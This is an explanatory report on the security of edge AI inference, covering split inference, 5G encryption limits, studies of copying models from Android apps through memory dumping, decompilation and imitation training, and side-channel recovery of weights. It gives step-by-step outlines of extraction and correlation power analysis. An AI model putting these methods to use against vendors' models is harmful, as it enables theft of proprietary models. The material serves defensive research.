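# Security and Privacy of Edge AI Inference in Wireless Networks

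## What is edge AI inference, and who could attack it?

Edge AI inference means running a trained machine-learning model on or near the device that needs the answer, instead of in a distant data centre. The model may run on a phone, a sensor or a computer at a mobile base station, or be split between two machines connected by radio. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of edge AI security, counts everything from wearable gadgets to small data centres on factory sites as edge devices. Most of the security problems of edge inference arise because these devices are, according to the survey, much less protected than central systems, whose operators can watch every access and every result.

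### From a photo to an answer

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, often at great expense, and inference applies them to new inputs without changing them. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. An inner layer's outputs are called features, or activations.

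Suppose someone photographs a medicine label and asks a phone aloud whether the drug is safe with alcohol. Speech recognition turns the question into text, and the language model's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A multilayer image encoder turns the photo into features that the language model can process alongside the tokens. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides what follows into two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole input at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces one further token at a time, each depending on everything before it. To avoid repeating work, the machine keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, so a server in the middle of a conversation holds a trace of that conversation in memory.

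Where a model can run depends largely on its size. According to Chen and colleagues, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, while a high-end data-centre processor may have 80 GB. Google's Gemini Nano, built for phones, has versions with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, would reduce the larger version to about 1.6 GB at four bits per weight.

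The same survey lists the usual drawbacks of relying on a distant cloud: delay that grows on congested links, the bandwidth that long prompts and video consume, the legal risk of moving medical or financial records, and loss of service where coverage is poor. Engineers address these problems with four arrangements, and the medicine question takes a different path through each.

### The whole model on the device

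When the model runs on the phone, the user can ask about the photo without anything crossing the radio link. The phone may have downloaded the model over that link earlier. *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, part of the 5G service requirements from the mobile standards body 3GPP, provides for phones that download models as needed, because a phone cannot store every model it might use.

Device makers like running the model on the device because it works offline, spares them the cost of a server and keeps the input local. The drawback is that the model has to be smaller and is usually weaker. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, used less energy than a nearby server with a graphics processor. The server computed faster, but in some configurations the overhead of delivering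 the answer token by token cancelled part of that advantage.

All the weights are now stored on hardware the customer owns. Someone with physical or privileged software access can copy the complete model from storage (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*).

### The whole model on an edge server

The phone can instead send the photo and the text of the question to an edge server, a computer at or near the base station. The server holds all the model's weights, runs every layer and streams the answer back. This lets the operator offer a larger model than a phone could run, share one machine among many users and keep traffic off the long links to the cloud. In an AI-RAN, the same computers also process the radio signals.

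*Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (Wu, Lyu et al., 2026) measured this arrangement by running Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on a Jetson as the device and a server with a consumer graphics card. Software simulated delay and packet loss on the link between them. A 200-token text question used 0.4 KB of uplink traffic, and the first token of the answer arrived after 73 milliseconds, about 66 of which were spent on the server's computation. The radio link therefore matters little for text, though a photo would add far more data.

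Chen and colleagues list stronger privacy among the benefits. This is true in a limited sense, because the data travels a shorter distance and fewer parties handle it. But the edge server still receives the question in readable form, as a cloud server would.

### Split inference

In split inference, the phone runs the first layers and sends the resulting features to the server, which runs the rest. The aim in the 3GPP requirements is to offload the heavy computation while keeping the "privacy-sensitive and delay-sensitive parts" on the device. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describes a typical division for a request with a picture, in which the user's side holds the image encoder, the token embedding (which turns each token into a list of numbers), the component that fits image features to the language model, and the first few layers of the language model. The medicine label and the question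 therefore leave the phone as a block of features.

That block can be large. In Wu and colleagues' test, the phone's side ran one layer of 32 and sent 2.3 MB for the same 200-token question, nearly six thousand times as much as the text itself. The first token took 367 milliseconds to arrive. With a few milliseconds of added delay and one per cent packet loss in each direction, the wait grew to 1.28 seconds, compared with 85 milliseconds for the edge server working alone. Saving time or bandwidth is therefore not a good reason to use split inference for text. It may be for video and laser scans, because the raw data could saturate the uplink while compressed features might not.

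For text, only the privacy argument remains, and it is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that someone may be able to reconstruct the input from the features. In both designs, the server also runs the final layers and so produces the answer, and an answer such as "do not take this drug with alcohol" reveals much of the question. Chen and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this second leak by keeping the first and last layers on the device and running only the middle ones in the cloud.

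The weights are also divided, so a thief who opens the phone finds only the first layers. If the model is public, the thief can download the rest.

### Several devices, or a small and a large model

When no single device can hold the model, several devices can form a chain, with each running a few layers. A household's phone, laptop and television could answer the medicine question this way. Each helper holds the weights of its own layers and receives the features from the device before it. Chen and colleagues think this is most useful where nearby machines have fast links, but they also cite a system that uses idle computers lent by research groups and volunteers who are strangers to the user.

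Collaborative decoding pairs a small model stored on the phone with a large one stored on the server. In its common form, speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. In the version that Wu and colleagues built, the phone first sends the question as token numbers, which the server can read as easily as the words. The server returns the first token and 6.3 MB of the large model's features, which the small model needs for drafting. In each round after that, the phone sends drafted tokens and the server returns verified ones.

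The purpose is speed, but this version was slower than the edge server alone, averaging 64 milliseconds for each later token against 41. Drafting on the small device took 28 of the 64 milliseconds and the link took about 16, which together exceeded the time the server saved by checking several tokens at once. Wu and colleagues caution that the large downlink transfer comes from their chosen method, EAGLE-3, and that other kinds of speculative decoding may not require it.

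### What there is to protect, and from whom

Edge AI inference involves four things that need protection. The model is valuable to whoever trained it and the user's input may be private, so both need what security engineers usually call confidentiality. The answer needs confidentiality too, as the medicine example shows, and it needs integrity, which means it must be the answer the model would really give. The service needs availability, which means it must work when someone needs it.

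Defenders disagree about who the enemy is. Wingarz and colleagues distinguish users, the providers who create a model and the operators who run the hardware, and note that at the edge these roles overlap. The owner of a phone is the person whose photo needs protecting and also, from the model maker's point of view, a likely thief. Six kinds of attacker matter in what follows:

- The device's owner has the hardware in hand and can take administrator rights.
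- Another app on the same device has no such rights, but shares the processor, the memory and the battery.
- A radio eavesdropper needs only an antenna within range. A more active one can also jam the link or inject signals.
- The server's operator controls the machine that decrypts the request and computes on it.
- Another tenant is a different customer whose software runs on the same server.
- A dishonest helper device has agreed to run some of the layers.

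Research papers most often assume that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol correctly while its operator tries to learn private data from whatever arrives. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), for example, assumes that the edge and cloud servers carry out every step faithfully but may try to reconstruct the input, infer sensitive features or deduce the prediction, and may pool their observations to do so. The honest-but-curious assumption excludes an operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper model or edits the answer, so a defence that succeeds under it may do nothing to protect the integrity of the answer.

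Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's weights. If those weights are public, as Llama's are, a server's operator can mount such an attack because it knows the layers on the phone as well as its own. A black-box attacker relies only on the inputs and outputs it can observe, but it may still be able to collect examples to learn from. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes an adversary that acts as a helper, running a block of layers without interfering with the computation. It can also join as an ordinary user, submit its own pictures and collect the matching features before anyone else's photo arrives.

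A helper that interferes can make the answer wrong. The closest evidence comes from groups of cooperating language models, not from edge devices that split one model's layers between them. *Among Us* (2026) found in experiments on ten datasets that malicious members lowered the group's performance, and that identifying and isolating them recovered most of the loss.

The table shows what each attacker can reach, assuming that encryption protects the link and that the operating system and the server isolate programs from each other. "Side channels" are leaks through physical or timing effects, such as power use or delays.

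| Attacker | Whole model on the device | Whole model on an edge server | Split inference | Several devices or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device's owner | Can copy all weights and change answers | Can query the model, but not read its weights | Can copy the first layers and change the features sent | Can copy the small model, or the layers on that device |
| Another app | Side channels; can drain the battery | Side channels from the app that sends the request | Side channels from the first layers | Side channels from the local model or layers |
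| Radio eavesdropper | Nothing during the request | Packet sizes and timing; can jam the link | Packet sizes and timing; can jam the link | Packet sizes and timing over many exchanges; can jam the link |
| Server's operator | No part in the request | Sees input and answer; holds all weights; can change the answer | Sees features and usually the answer; holds the later layers; can change the answer | With a large model on the server: sees prompt, drafts and answer; can change the answer |
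| Another tenant | No part in the request | Side channels; can slow the service | Side channels; can slow the service | Side channels and slowdowns where there is a server |
| Dishonest helper | No part in the request | No part in the request | No part in the request | Sees the features it receives; holds its own layers; can change what it passes on |

Research on these threats is uneven. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on on-device inference and found that about a quarter of the attack papers concern model theft, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern inputs crafted to cause wrong answers, but the review found no defence papers on this threat. The proportions are rough because the sample includes only 17 attack papers, but they show that defence research leans towards protecting the vendor's property.

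### What link encryption covers

Two kinds of encryption normally protect a request in transit, and they end in different places. 5G air-interface encryption covers the radio hop. The phone and the base station derive a shared key, and the base station decrypts the user's data on arrival. 3GPP's *13 Security*, a chapter of its description of the 5G radio network, gives the base station as the end point for both the encryption of user data and its integrity protection, which lets the receiver detect alterations. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, runs between the app and the server program, so the base station forwards data that it cannot read.

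An eavesdropper without the keys cannot read the photo, the features or the answer under either scheme. On the radio hop, though, protection depends on the operator's settings. 3GPP's *TS 33.501*, the 5G security standard, requires base stations to support encryption and integrity protection of user data but makes both "optional to use", though it recommends encryption wherever regulations permit. Every base station must also implement a null cipher, which leaves data unencrypted. An app that sends features to an edge server should therefore use TLS or something equivalent, even if the network encrypts the data too.

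Neither scheme hides anything from the server, which has to multiply the features by its weights and, with ordinary encryption, must decrypt them first. The threat model in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) rightly separates network attackers from the cloud provider. The attackers may record, replay or modify packets but lack the keys, while the provider sees "decrypted feature tensors". *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) names two parties who might try to reconstruct the user's text from the features: someone intercepting the traffic, whom encryption stops, and a malicious server operator, whom it does not.

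The same holds for a base station. Anyone who obtains its air-interface keys can read traffic that has no further protection, so the 5G standard requires physical protection or a secure environment for equipment that handles user data in cleartext. If the edge server is in the same cabinet, TLS traffic is also decrypted there. Hiding the data from the server itself requires either trusted hardware, which isolates a computation from the machine's operator, or cryptography that computes on encrypted data.

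Some proposals for 6G would weaken even the protection against outsiders. In one family of designs, a neural network maps features directly onto the radio waveform without first turning them into bits, so that a poor signal degrades the result gradually instead of making it fail suddenly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* that conventional digital encryption is hard to apply to such a signal, which raises the risk of leakage.

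## Can someone copy a model from a phone or other edge device?

Someone who owns the device can often copy a model from it. Most of the evidence comes from small vision models inside Android apps. Language models on phones face the same basic problem, but nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of them.

Whoever copies a model is likely to be an ordinary customer, or a rival firm posing as one, who installs the app on their own phone and experiments for as long as they like. They can copy the model through software in four main ways: taking the model file out of the app, reading the weights from memory while the app runs, decompiling a model that the developer has turned into a program, or training an imitation on the model's answers. Measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions can also reveal parts of a model.

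### Taking the file out of the app

An Android app is a compressed package that free tools can unpack. If the developer has not encrypted the model, anyone can copy it from the package. It is an ordinary file, often with a recognisable extension such as .tflite, the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite framework for phones.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) made an early large count of apps that leave their models unprotected. They collected 46,753 popular and recently updated apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, searched each app's code for the names of machine-learning frameworks, and then looked for model files. To tell encrypted files from readable ones, they measured how random the bytes looked. Of the 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, 602, or 41 per cent, left them unprotected. On Google Play, only about a quarter of such apps protected their models.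 Protection was most common, at 79 per cent, among apps built with software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models to other developers and would lose more from a leak than most companies.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same scanner on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. About 49 per cent of all the models, and 34 per cent of the distinct ones, were readable without decryption, so unprotected models appear in more apps, on average, than protected ones. Comparing the 49 per cent with Sun and colleagues' earlier 41 per cent would not show a trend, because the earlier figure counts apps and the newer one counts models. Within the newer sample, though, the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023.

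Scanning app packages misses any model that an app downloads after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and inferred that these apps download one later. This limitation was minor in 2020, when the models the team listed ranged from 60 KB to 20 MB. It probably matters far more for language models, because their size gives developers good reason to deliver them separately.

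That may be one reason there is so little evidence on language models. Huang, Zheng and colleagues write in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) that research on phones has concentrated on image classification and left the security of language processing unexplored. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes trusted hardware for language models on phones, cites an earlier study of mobile apps for its claim that most apps leave models unprotected. Many phone-sized language models are also public. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma 4 models, for example, so an attacker gains nothing by copying one from a phone. The models at risk are proprietary ones and public ones that a company has trained further on its own data.

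### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Like an edge server, a phone cannot compute on weights protected by ordinary encryption, so the app must decrypt them and keep them in memory while it runs the model. The decryption key must also reach the phone. An owner with administrator rights can therefore wait for the app to decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that copies decrypted models from a running app's memory. It uses Frida, a free program for inserting code into a running app, to detect when the app reserves large blocks of memory. The tool copies each block just before the app releases it, because by then the model is fully loaded and decrypted. This default method captured 12 of the 15 models that the team describes in detail. One loan app had encrypted each of its models, bundled them and encrypted the bundle, but the team still found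 the unencrypted weights in memory.

To test whether it could extract protected models, the team selected 82 apps and managed to start the machine-learning function in 29 of them. It extracted models from 18 apps, which is 62 per cent of those 29 and 22 per cent of all 82. The figure of 66 per cent in the paper's abstract, which later papers repeat, is therefore incorrect. But developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so the successful extractions affected 347 apps in the wider collection.

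Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete model. Some apps resisted the inserted code, some never ran their models during the test, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory, which will probably get harder as new frameworks introduce new formats.

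This is evidence that encrypted models are not easy to take. Memory extraction is slow manual work, and Nayan and colleagues conclude that even traditional encryption is highly effective against large-scale copying. Decryption is also fast, taking a Pixel 6 phone 0.02 seconds for a 1 MB model. But several extraction attempts failed because the researchers could not reach the function that uses the model. A thief with the right bank account or phone number could reach it, and a thief who wants one particular model can spend weeks extracting it.

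Vendors have had few better ways to protect their models. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of the five said they lacked a practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware support. Hardware can protect a model with a trusted execution environment, which isolates part of the processor so that even the operating system cannot read the decrypted weights.

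### Using the model without opening it

A thief who only wants the model's answers can get them without finding the weights, by reusing the app's own code to decrypt the model, prepare the input and run inference. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automated this reuse.

Android apps usually run their models in a native library, which is machine code that the rest of the app calls through a few entry points. The tool finds the library, traces back to the functions that call it, and works out the order and settings for calling them. It then writes a script that starts the app and calls those functions with any picture the attacker supplies. If the app checks a licence before loading the model, the script has the app run that check with the app's own valid licence.

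The team tested the attack on 1,511 of the most-installed Google Play apps with on-device machine learning, taken from a September 2021 list. They obtained meaningful results from 1,250, or 83 per cent. Of the tested apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, which should have made the files hard for an outsider to read. The attack still worked on 88 per cent of those, because the app itself can read the format.

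The attack produces a working black box, so the 83 per cent figure does not show that those apps gave up their weights. The thief has to keep the app running somewhere, perhaps on a rented server from which they sell the answers to others. The method assumes that common tools can unpack the app, so it does not cover heavily hardened apps. The study did not include iPhones.

### Decompiling a model that has become a program

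Some developers go further and remove the model file. A deep-learning compiler, such as the open-source TVM, translates the layers and weights into a single program for a particular processor. A thief who unpacks the app then finds machine code, with no labels to show which part is which layer.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, showed that this translation can be reversed for common vision models. Their tool works in four steps:

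1. A standard reverse-engineering program, Ghidra, turns the machine code into rough source code.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads each function and identifies its operation. The arithmetic often makes this easy. Repeated multiplication by 0.020408, for instance, is division by 49, which suggests that the function averages patches of seven by seven values.
3. The tool runs the program on any valid input and records the memory addresses that each function uses. If one function writes to an address and another reads from it, the two layers are connected.
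4. It copies the weights from the recorded addresses and rebuilds the model in PyTorch, a framework in which anyone can run or retrain it.

The team tried this on 96 programs compiled from 12 vision models. For the 88 that did not use quantisation, the rebuilt models were nearly identical to the originals once the team had fixed the decompiler's mistakes, some of them by hand. For the eight quantised programs, the rebuilt model's first choice matched the original's 72 per cent of the time on average and 26 per cent in the worst case. These models choose among 1,000 categories, so even 26 per cent is far above chance. A model with the same structure, trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images the decompiler had used, never exceeded 0.6 per cent. The decompiler was therefore recovering the actual weights, though imperfectly. Quantisation was not designed to protect models, and it protected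 some more than others.

Developers could scramble the machine code to confuse Ghidra and the language model. Li and colleagues concede that this could make their tool ineffective, but deep-learning compilers do not offer scrambling as standard, and it might make the protected model slower or less accurate. They did not test the tool on language models. Software that runs language models usually keeps the weights in a separate file and loads them when it starts, so a thief can instead copy the file or read the memory.

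### Training an imitation on the answers

Someone who cannot reach the weights at all can still send inputs to the model and learn from what comes back. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the general procedure. Call the original model *M* and the imitation *M′*. The attacker chooses a set of inputs *Q*, no larger than some budget *B*, and records the answer *M*(*x*) for each input *x*. The attacker then trains *M′* to make its own answers as close as possible to the recorded ones, by minimising

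Σ ℓ(*M′*(*x*), *M*(*x*)), summed over every *x* in *Q*,

where ℓ is a measure of the difference between two answers. More efficient versions work in rounds and use what the imitation has learned so far to choose the next inputs.

Researchers judge a copied model by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a high-fidelity copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, which is useful to an attacker looking for inputs that will fool the original.

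A cloud provider can make this copying harder by limiting the number of queries per customer, looking for unusual patterns in them, or slightly distorting the answers. One defence that Nayan and colleagues review, called Prediction Poisoning, reduces an imitation's accuracy by up to 65 per cent and the original's by one or two per cent. Such defences work because the attacker can reach the model only through a machine that the provider controls.

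When a model runs on a phone, any code that counts queries runs on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can remove it or bypass it by calling the model directly. Ren and colleagues point out that their scripts avoid the query limits a server would impose. The only remaining limits are the phone's speed and how long the attacker is willing to wait. An operator who keeps the whole model on an edge server can still limit queries.

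Nayan and colleagues doubt that imitation is practical on small devices. Even an efficient attack may need around 10,000 queries, which visibly increases power consumption, so a defender might notice and stop it. This is a good objection when a malicious app attacks somebody else's phone, but a weak one when the attacker owns the phone and can leave it plugged in overnight.

A better reason for doubt is that hardly anyone has tested imitation on real app models. Nayan and colleagues used ML-Doctor, a published attack toolkit, to reproduce accuracies of 92 to 94 per cent in its makers' laboratory setting. They then found eight models from real apps in the right file format, but the toolkit could not load any of them. In any case, a phone owner who can copy the exact weights does not need an approximation. Imitation matters more for models on edge servers and for the minority of phone models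 whose weights are properly protected.

### What a copy makes possible

Someone who copies a model can use it without paying for a licence or developing their own. According to prices that Sun and colleagues collected, one supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its face-recognition models offline. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost $772,040, but this is only a rough guide because $725,000 of it is a year's pay for a hypothetical team of five engineers. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps contained the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They consider illegal use likely but did not prove it.

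A copied file doesn't include instructions for using the model. The thief has to know what size of picture the model takes as input and what each output number means. Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81 per cent of the apps in their study contained directly usable models. Nayan and colleagues are less confident that copied models can be used directly, particularly those from unusual frameworks.

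**White-box attacks.** A copy also helps an attacker find small changes to an input that make the model answer wrongly. Attackers can find these changes efficiently by computing a gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the model's output. TensorFlow Lite files can be used to run a model but not to compute gradients, so attackers used to develop their attacks on a similar public model and hope that they would also work on the real one.

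Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, removed this obstacle with REOM, a tool that converts phone models into a form that allows gradients. They searched 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them, mostly because models for phones use compressed number formats and special operations. REOM replaces or removes those parts, and it converted 92.6 per cent of the models. Attacks developed on the converted copies succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for attacks developed on a similar model, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller.

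The risk is greater when apps share a model. Sun and colleagues found one liveness detector, a model that checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, in 81 apps. An attacker who finds a weakness in one app's copy may therefore be able to exploit it in the other 80. Huang and colleagues object that attacks through altered inputs are often impractical on phones, because the attacker cannot control what somebody else's camera records. This is true for most apps but much less so for identity checks, because a fraudster applying for a loan in another person's name is holding the phone. An attacker can also alter the copied model and put it back into an app for other people to install.

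Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to fit the examples they were trained on more closely than new ones. The attacker runs the person's record through the model and compares the error with the errors on similar records known not to have been used in training. An unusually low error suggests that the record was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, being in the training set reveals the person's diagnosis.

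An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its exact error, examine the features in every layer and test thousands of records unobserved, while someone with only black-box access sees just the final answer, which may be a single word. Nayan and colleagues list membership inference among the attacks that a stolen model makes easier, and give a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes as an example target. The app-store studies focused on theft, reuse and wrong answers, so it remains unclear how much the models in real apps reveal about the people in their training data.

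Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. According to research that Nayan and colleagues cite, it protects the training data effectively, but its effect on model extraction is uncertain. An attacker may still copy a model trained this way, but will learn less about the people whose records were used to train it.

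### Making copying harder

Obfuscation tries to make a stolen model unreadable. The simplest tools remove the names of layers, and others add false layers, disguise the weights or convert the model into C++ code. Huang and colleagues compare several, including ModelObfuscator, which slows the model by only about one per cent but uses about 20 per cent more memory and adds between 3 and 60 MB to the app. Its developers later found that an attacker who watches the app run can undo much of the obfuscation. With their next tool, DynaMO, such an attacker could extract 53 per cent of the weights instead of 99 per cent, but memory use rose by 28 per cent.

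Halving the loss is useful, but obfuscation has limits. The disguised model must still compute the same answers as the original, so the right calculation has to take place somewhere in memory. A thief can also run the disguised model as it is. Stronger schemes scramble the weights and keep the key inside trusted hardware.

Licence checks have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues found that developers usually ship the licence file inside the app, unprotected, so a thief can copy it along with the model. Online licences are better, because each phone must register with the supplier, who can count the registrations and charge for them.

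A tool called MMGuard ties the model more tightly to its app. It rewrites the model to give useful answers only when it receives a key derived from the app's digital signature, so a stolen model file is useless by itself. It also blocks start-up if anyone has altered the model. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.45 seconds to the start-up time. But the code that derives the key and checks the model runs on the thief's phone, where the thief can study or change it. An attacker who uses a script to operate the original app may not need to break the protection.

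### Proving that a copy is a copy

Watermarks and fingerprints do not prevent copying. They help an owner who suspects a theft to show that another company's model came from theirs.

To watermark a model, its owner adjusts some weights so that certain secret inputs produce answers that an independently trained model would be unlikely to give. The owner can then test a suspected copy by submitting those inputs and checking the answers, without seeing the copy's weights. THEMIS, which Huang and colleagues describe as the first practical tool for watermarking models already in phone apps, succeeded on 327 of 403 Google Play apps, or 81 per cent. When the tool had no labelled data, the model's accuracy on normal inputs fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points, which few developers would accept.

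To insert its watermark, THEMIS has to extract the model from the app, rebuild it in an editable form and put it back, much as a thief would. Some of its failures came from apps that resist repackaging or decrypt their models in an unfamiliar way. A developer who still has the original model can avoid these problems by adding a watermark before release.

A fingerprint identifies a model by features it already has, without changing it. The crudest is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Sun and colleagues used hashes to find the same encrypted model in different companies' apps. A hash identifies only exact copies, so changing a single weight or converting the file to another format defeats it. Behavioural fingerprints are more durable. The owner records the model's answers to a set of difficult inputs, including its characteristic mistakes, and checks whether the suspect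 model answers in the same way. Many developers start from the same public models, so two legitimate products may share some of those mistakes. The owner therefore has to choose inputs whose answers depend on the further training the owner gave the public model.

Both methods require the owner to query the suspect model and see its unaltered outputs. Huang and colleagues warn that a thief can weaken a watermark by converting the model to another framework or by adding code that filters its inputs and rewrites its outputs, without ordinary users noticing. The same filtering would hide many behavioural fingerprints. If the thief uses the copy privately, to practise attacks on the original or to test whose data was used to train it, the owner may never learn that the copy exists.

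## Do power use and electromagnetic emissions give away models or prompts?

Power use and electromagnetic emissions give away parts of both models and prompts. Researchers have recovered a model's structure, some of its weights and some of its output words from the electromagnetic signals of small edge devices, nearly always with a probe right against the hardware. As of November 2026, nobody had copied all the weights of a realistic trained model this way.

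Stealing a model's weights by measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions makes sense only when the attacker can't get them through software, for instance because the maker of a camera or drone has locked the device or keeps the weights inside trusted hardware. A phone owner who can copy the model file doesn't need these measurements. Stealing prompts involves a different attacker, someone who can get a probe close to another person's device.

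### How a signal reveals a weight

A processor uses slightly more power when a stored bit flips than when it stays the same. The changing current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil can pick up. A trace is an oscilloscope recording of either signal during one run of the model. Correlation power analysis, which cryptographers developed to extract secret keys from devices such as smartcards, combines many traces to work out a secret number. The calculation is the same for power and electromagnetic traces.

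It works on neural networks because a chip cannot multiply and add everything in one step. It keeps a running sum. If *s* is the sum so far, *w* the next weight and *x* the input that goes with it, the new sum is

*s*′ = *s* + *w* · *x*.

An attacker who knows *s* and *x* can find *w* as follows:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. List every value the weight could have. For 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are about 35,000.
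3. For each candidate and each input, calculate the new sum and count how many bits differ from the old one.
4. Compare these predicted counts with the signal measured at the moment of the addition. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and near 0 when they are unrelated.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation, use it to calculate the new sum, and start again with the next weight.

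Suppose the running sum is 5 (0101 in binary) and the weight is either 1 or 2. The attacker tries the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and measures signals of 11, 21 and 28 in arbitrary units.

| Input | New sum if the weight is 1 | Bits changed | New sum if the weight is 2 | Bits changed | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (0110) | 2 | 7 (0111) | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 (0111) | 1 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 21 |
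| 3 | 8 (1000) | 3 | 11 (1011) | 3 | 28 |

The signal has a correlation of 0.99 with the counts for a weight of 2 and 0.41 with those for a weight of 1, so the weight is probably 2. On a real chip, thousands of other operations add noise to every measurement, so the attacker needs hundreds of thousands or millions of traces instead of three.

### What the experiments required

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract model weights from Nvidia's graphics processors, mainly on its small Jetson boards. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU, a chip built only to run neural networks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) tried to read a language model's output and prompts from a Raspberry Pi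 5, a cheap single-board computer. All four papers gave the attacker considerable help.

| Attack | Device | Distance or contact | What the attacker knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano | Heatsink removed, probe between components on the board | Model structure, inputs, an identical board to practise on |
| Kraken, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the bare chip | Model structure, freely chosen inputs |
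| Kraken, long range | RTX 4090 desktop graphics card | Antenna 100 cm away, behind glass | Model structure, inputs, the first seven weights in a group of eight |
| TPUXtract | Coral Dev Board with an Edge TPU | Fan and heatsink removed, probe over the chip | Software framework, ability to run other models on the same device |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe against the underside, board unmodified | The model's public weights, labelled recordings to learn from |

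### Weights

On the Jetson Nano, BarraCUDA recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. Recording the traces took ten days, and some parameters needed up to 20 million traces. Each weight then took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

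The attack on the newer Orin Nano, which ran a version of the model with 8-bit weights, took only a day of recording and at most three million traces. But the team recovered just 316 parameters, all in the first layer. The chip adds four products to the running sum in a single step, so in deeper layers an attacker has to guess four weights at once, from about 4.3 billion combinations. The team thinks its own computers couldn't extract a whole model, but a well-funded company or state could.

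Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. That advice suits a factory that owns its cameras, but it does not help a model vendor whose customer is the attacker.

The close-range Kraken attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. It was the first to work on Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic on modern Nvidia chips. Earlier attacks predicted the bit changes in one thread of computation. The Kraken team added up the changes in all the threads that use the same weight at the same moment, then combined several moments at which the chip reuses that weight. For one weight, this ranked the correct value first after about 10,000 traces. The team also chose mostly zero inputs so that only one unknown weight at a time affected the sum.

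That trick does not work on language models, because they turn each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. The long-range test used the language model Llama 3.2 1B, so the team assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. After two million traces from a metre away, the correct value ranked first of 5,106 candidates in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This is good evidence that the signal carries that far, but the team calls exploiting it "not yet practical".

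It does identify a risk for companies that adapt public models with LoRA, a common method that leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. A thief would need to extract only the additional set, which may be a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

### Structure

Attacks on weights assume that the attacker already knows the number, type and size of the model's layers. TPUXtract recovers this information but not the weights. The attacker records a trace of the unknown model once, then runs about 5,500 possible versions of the first layer on the same device and keeps the one whose trace matches best. The attacker then fixes that layer and repeats the process for each subsequent layer.

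Across 18 real vision models, the method identified 99.91 per cent of the settings correctly. A typical mistake was to count 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The search took about three hours per layer. That added up to about three and a half days for MobileNet V1, which has 28 layers, and about a month for the largest model, which has 242 layers.

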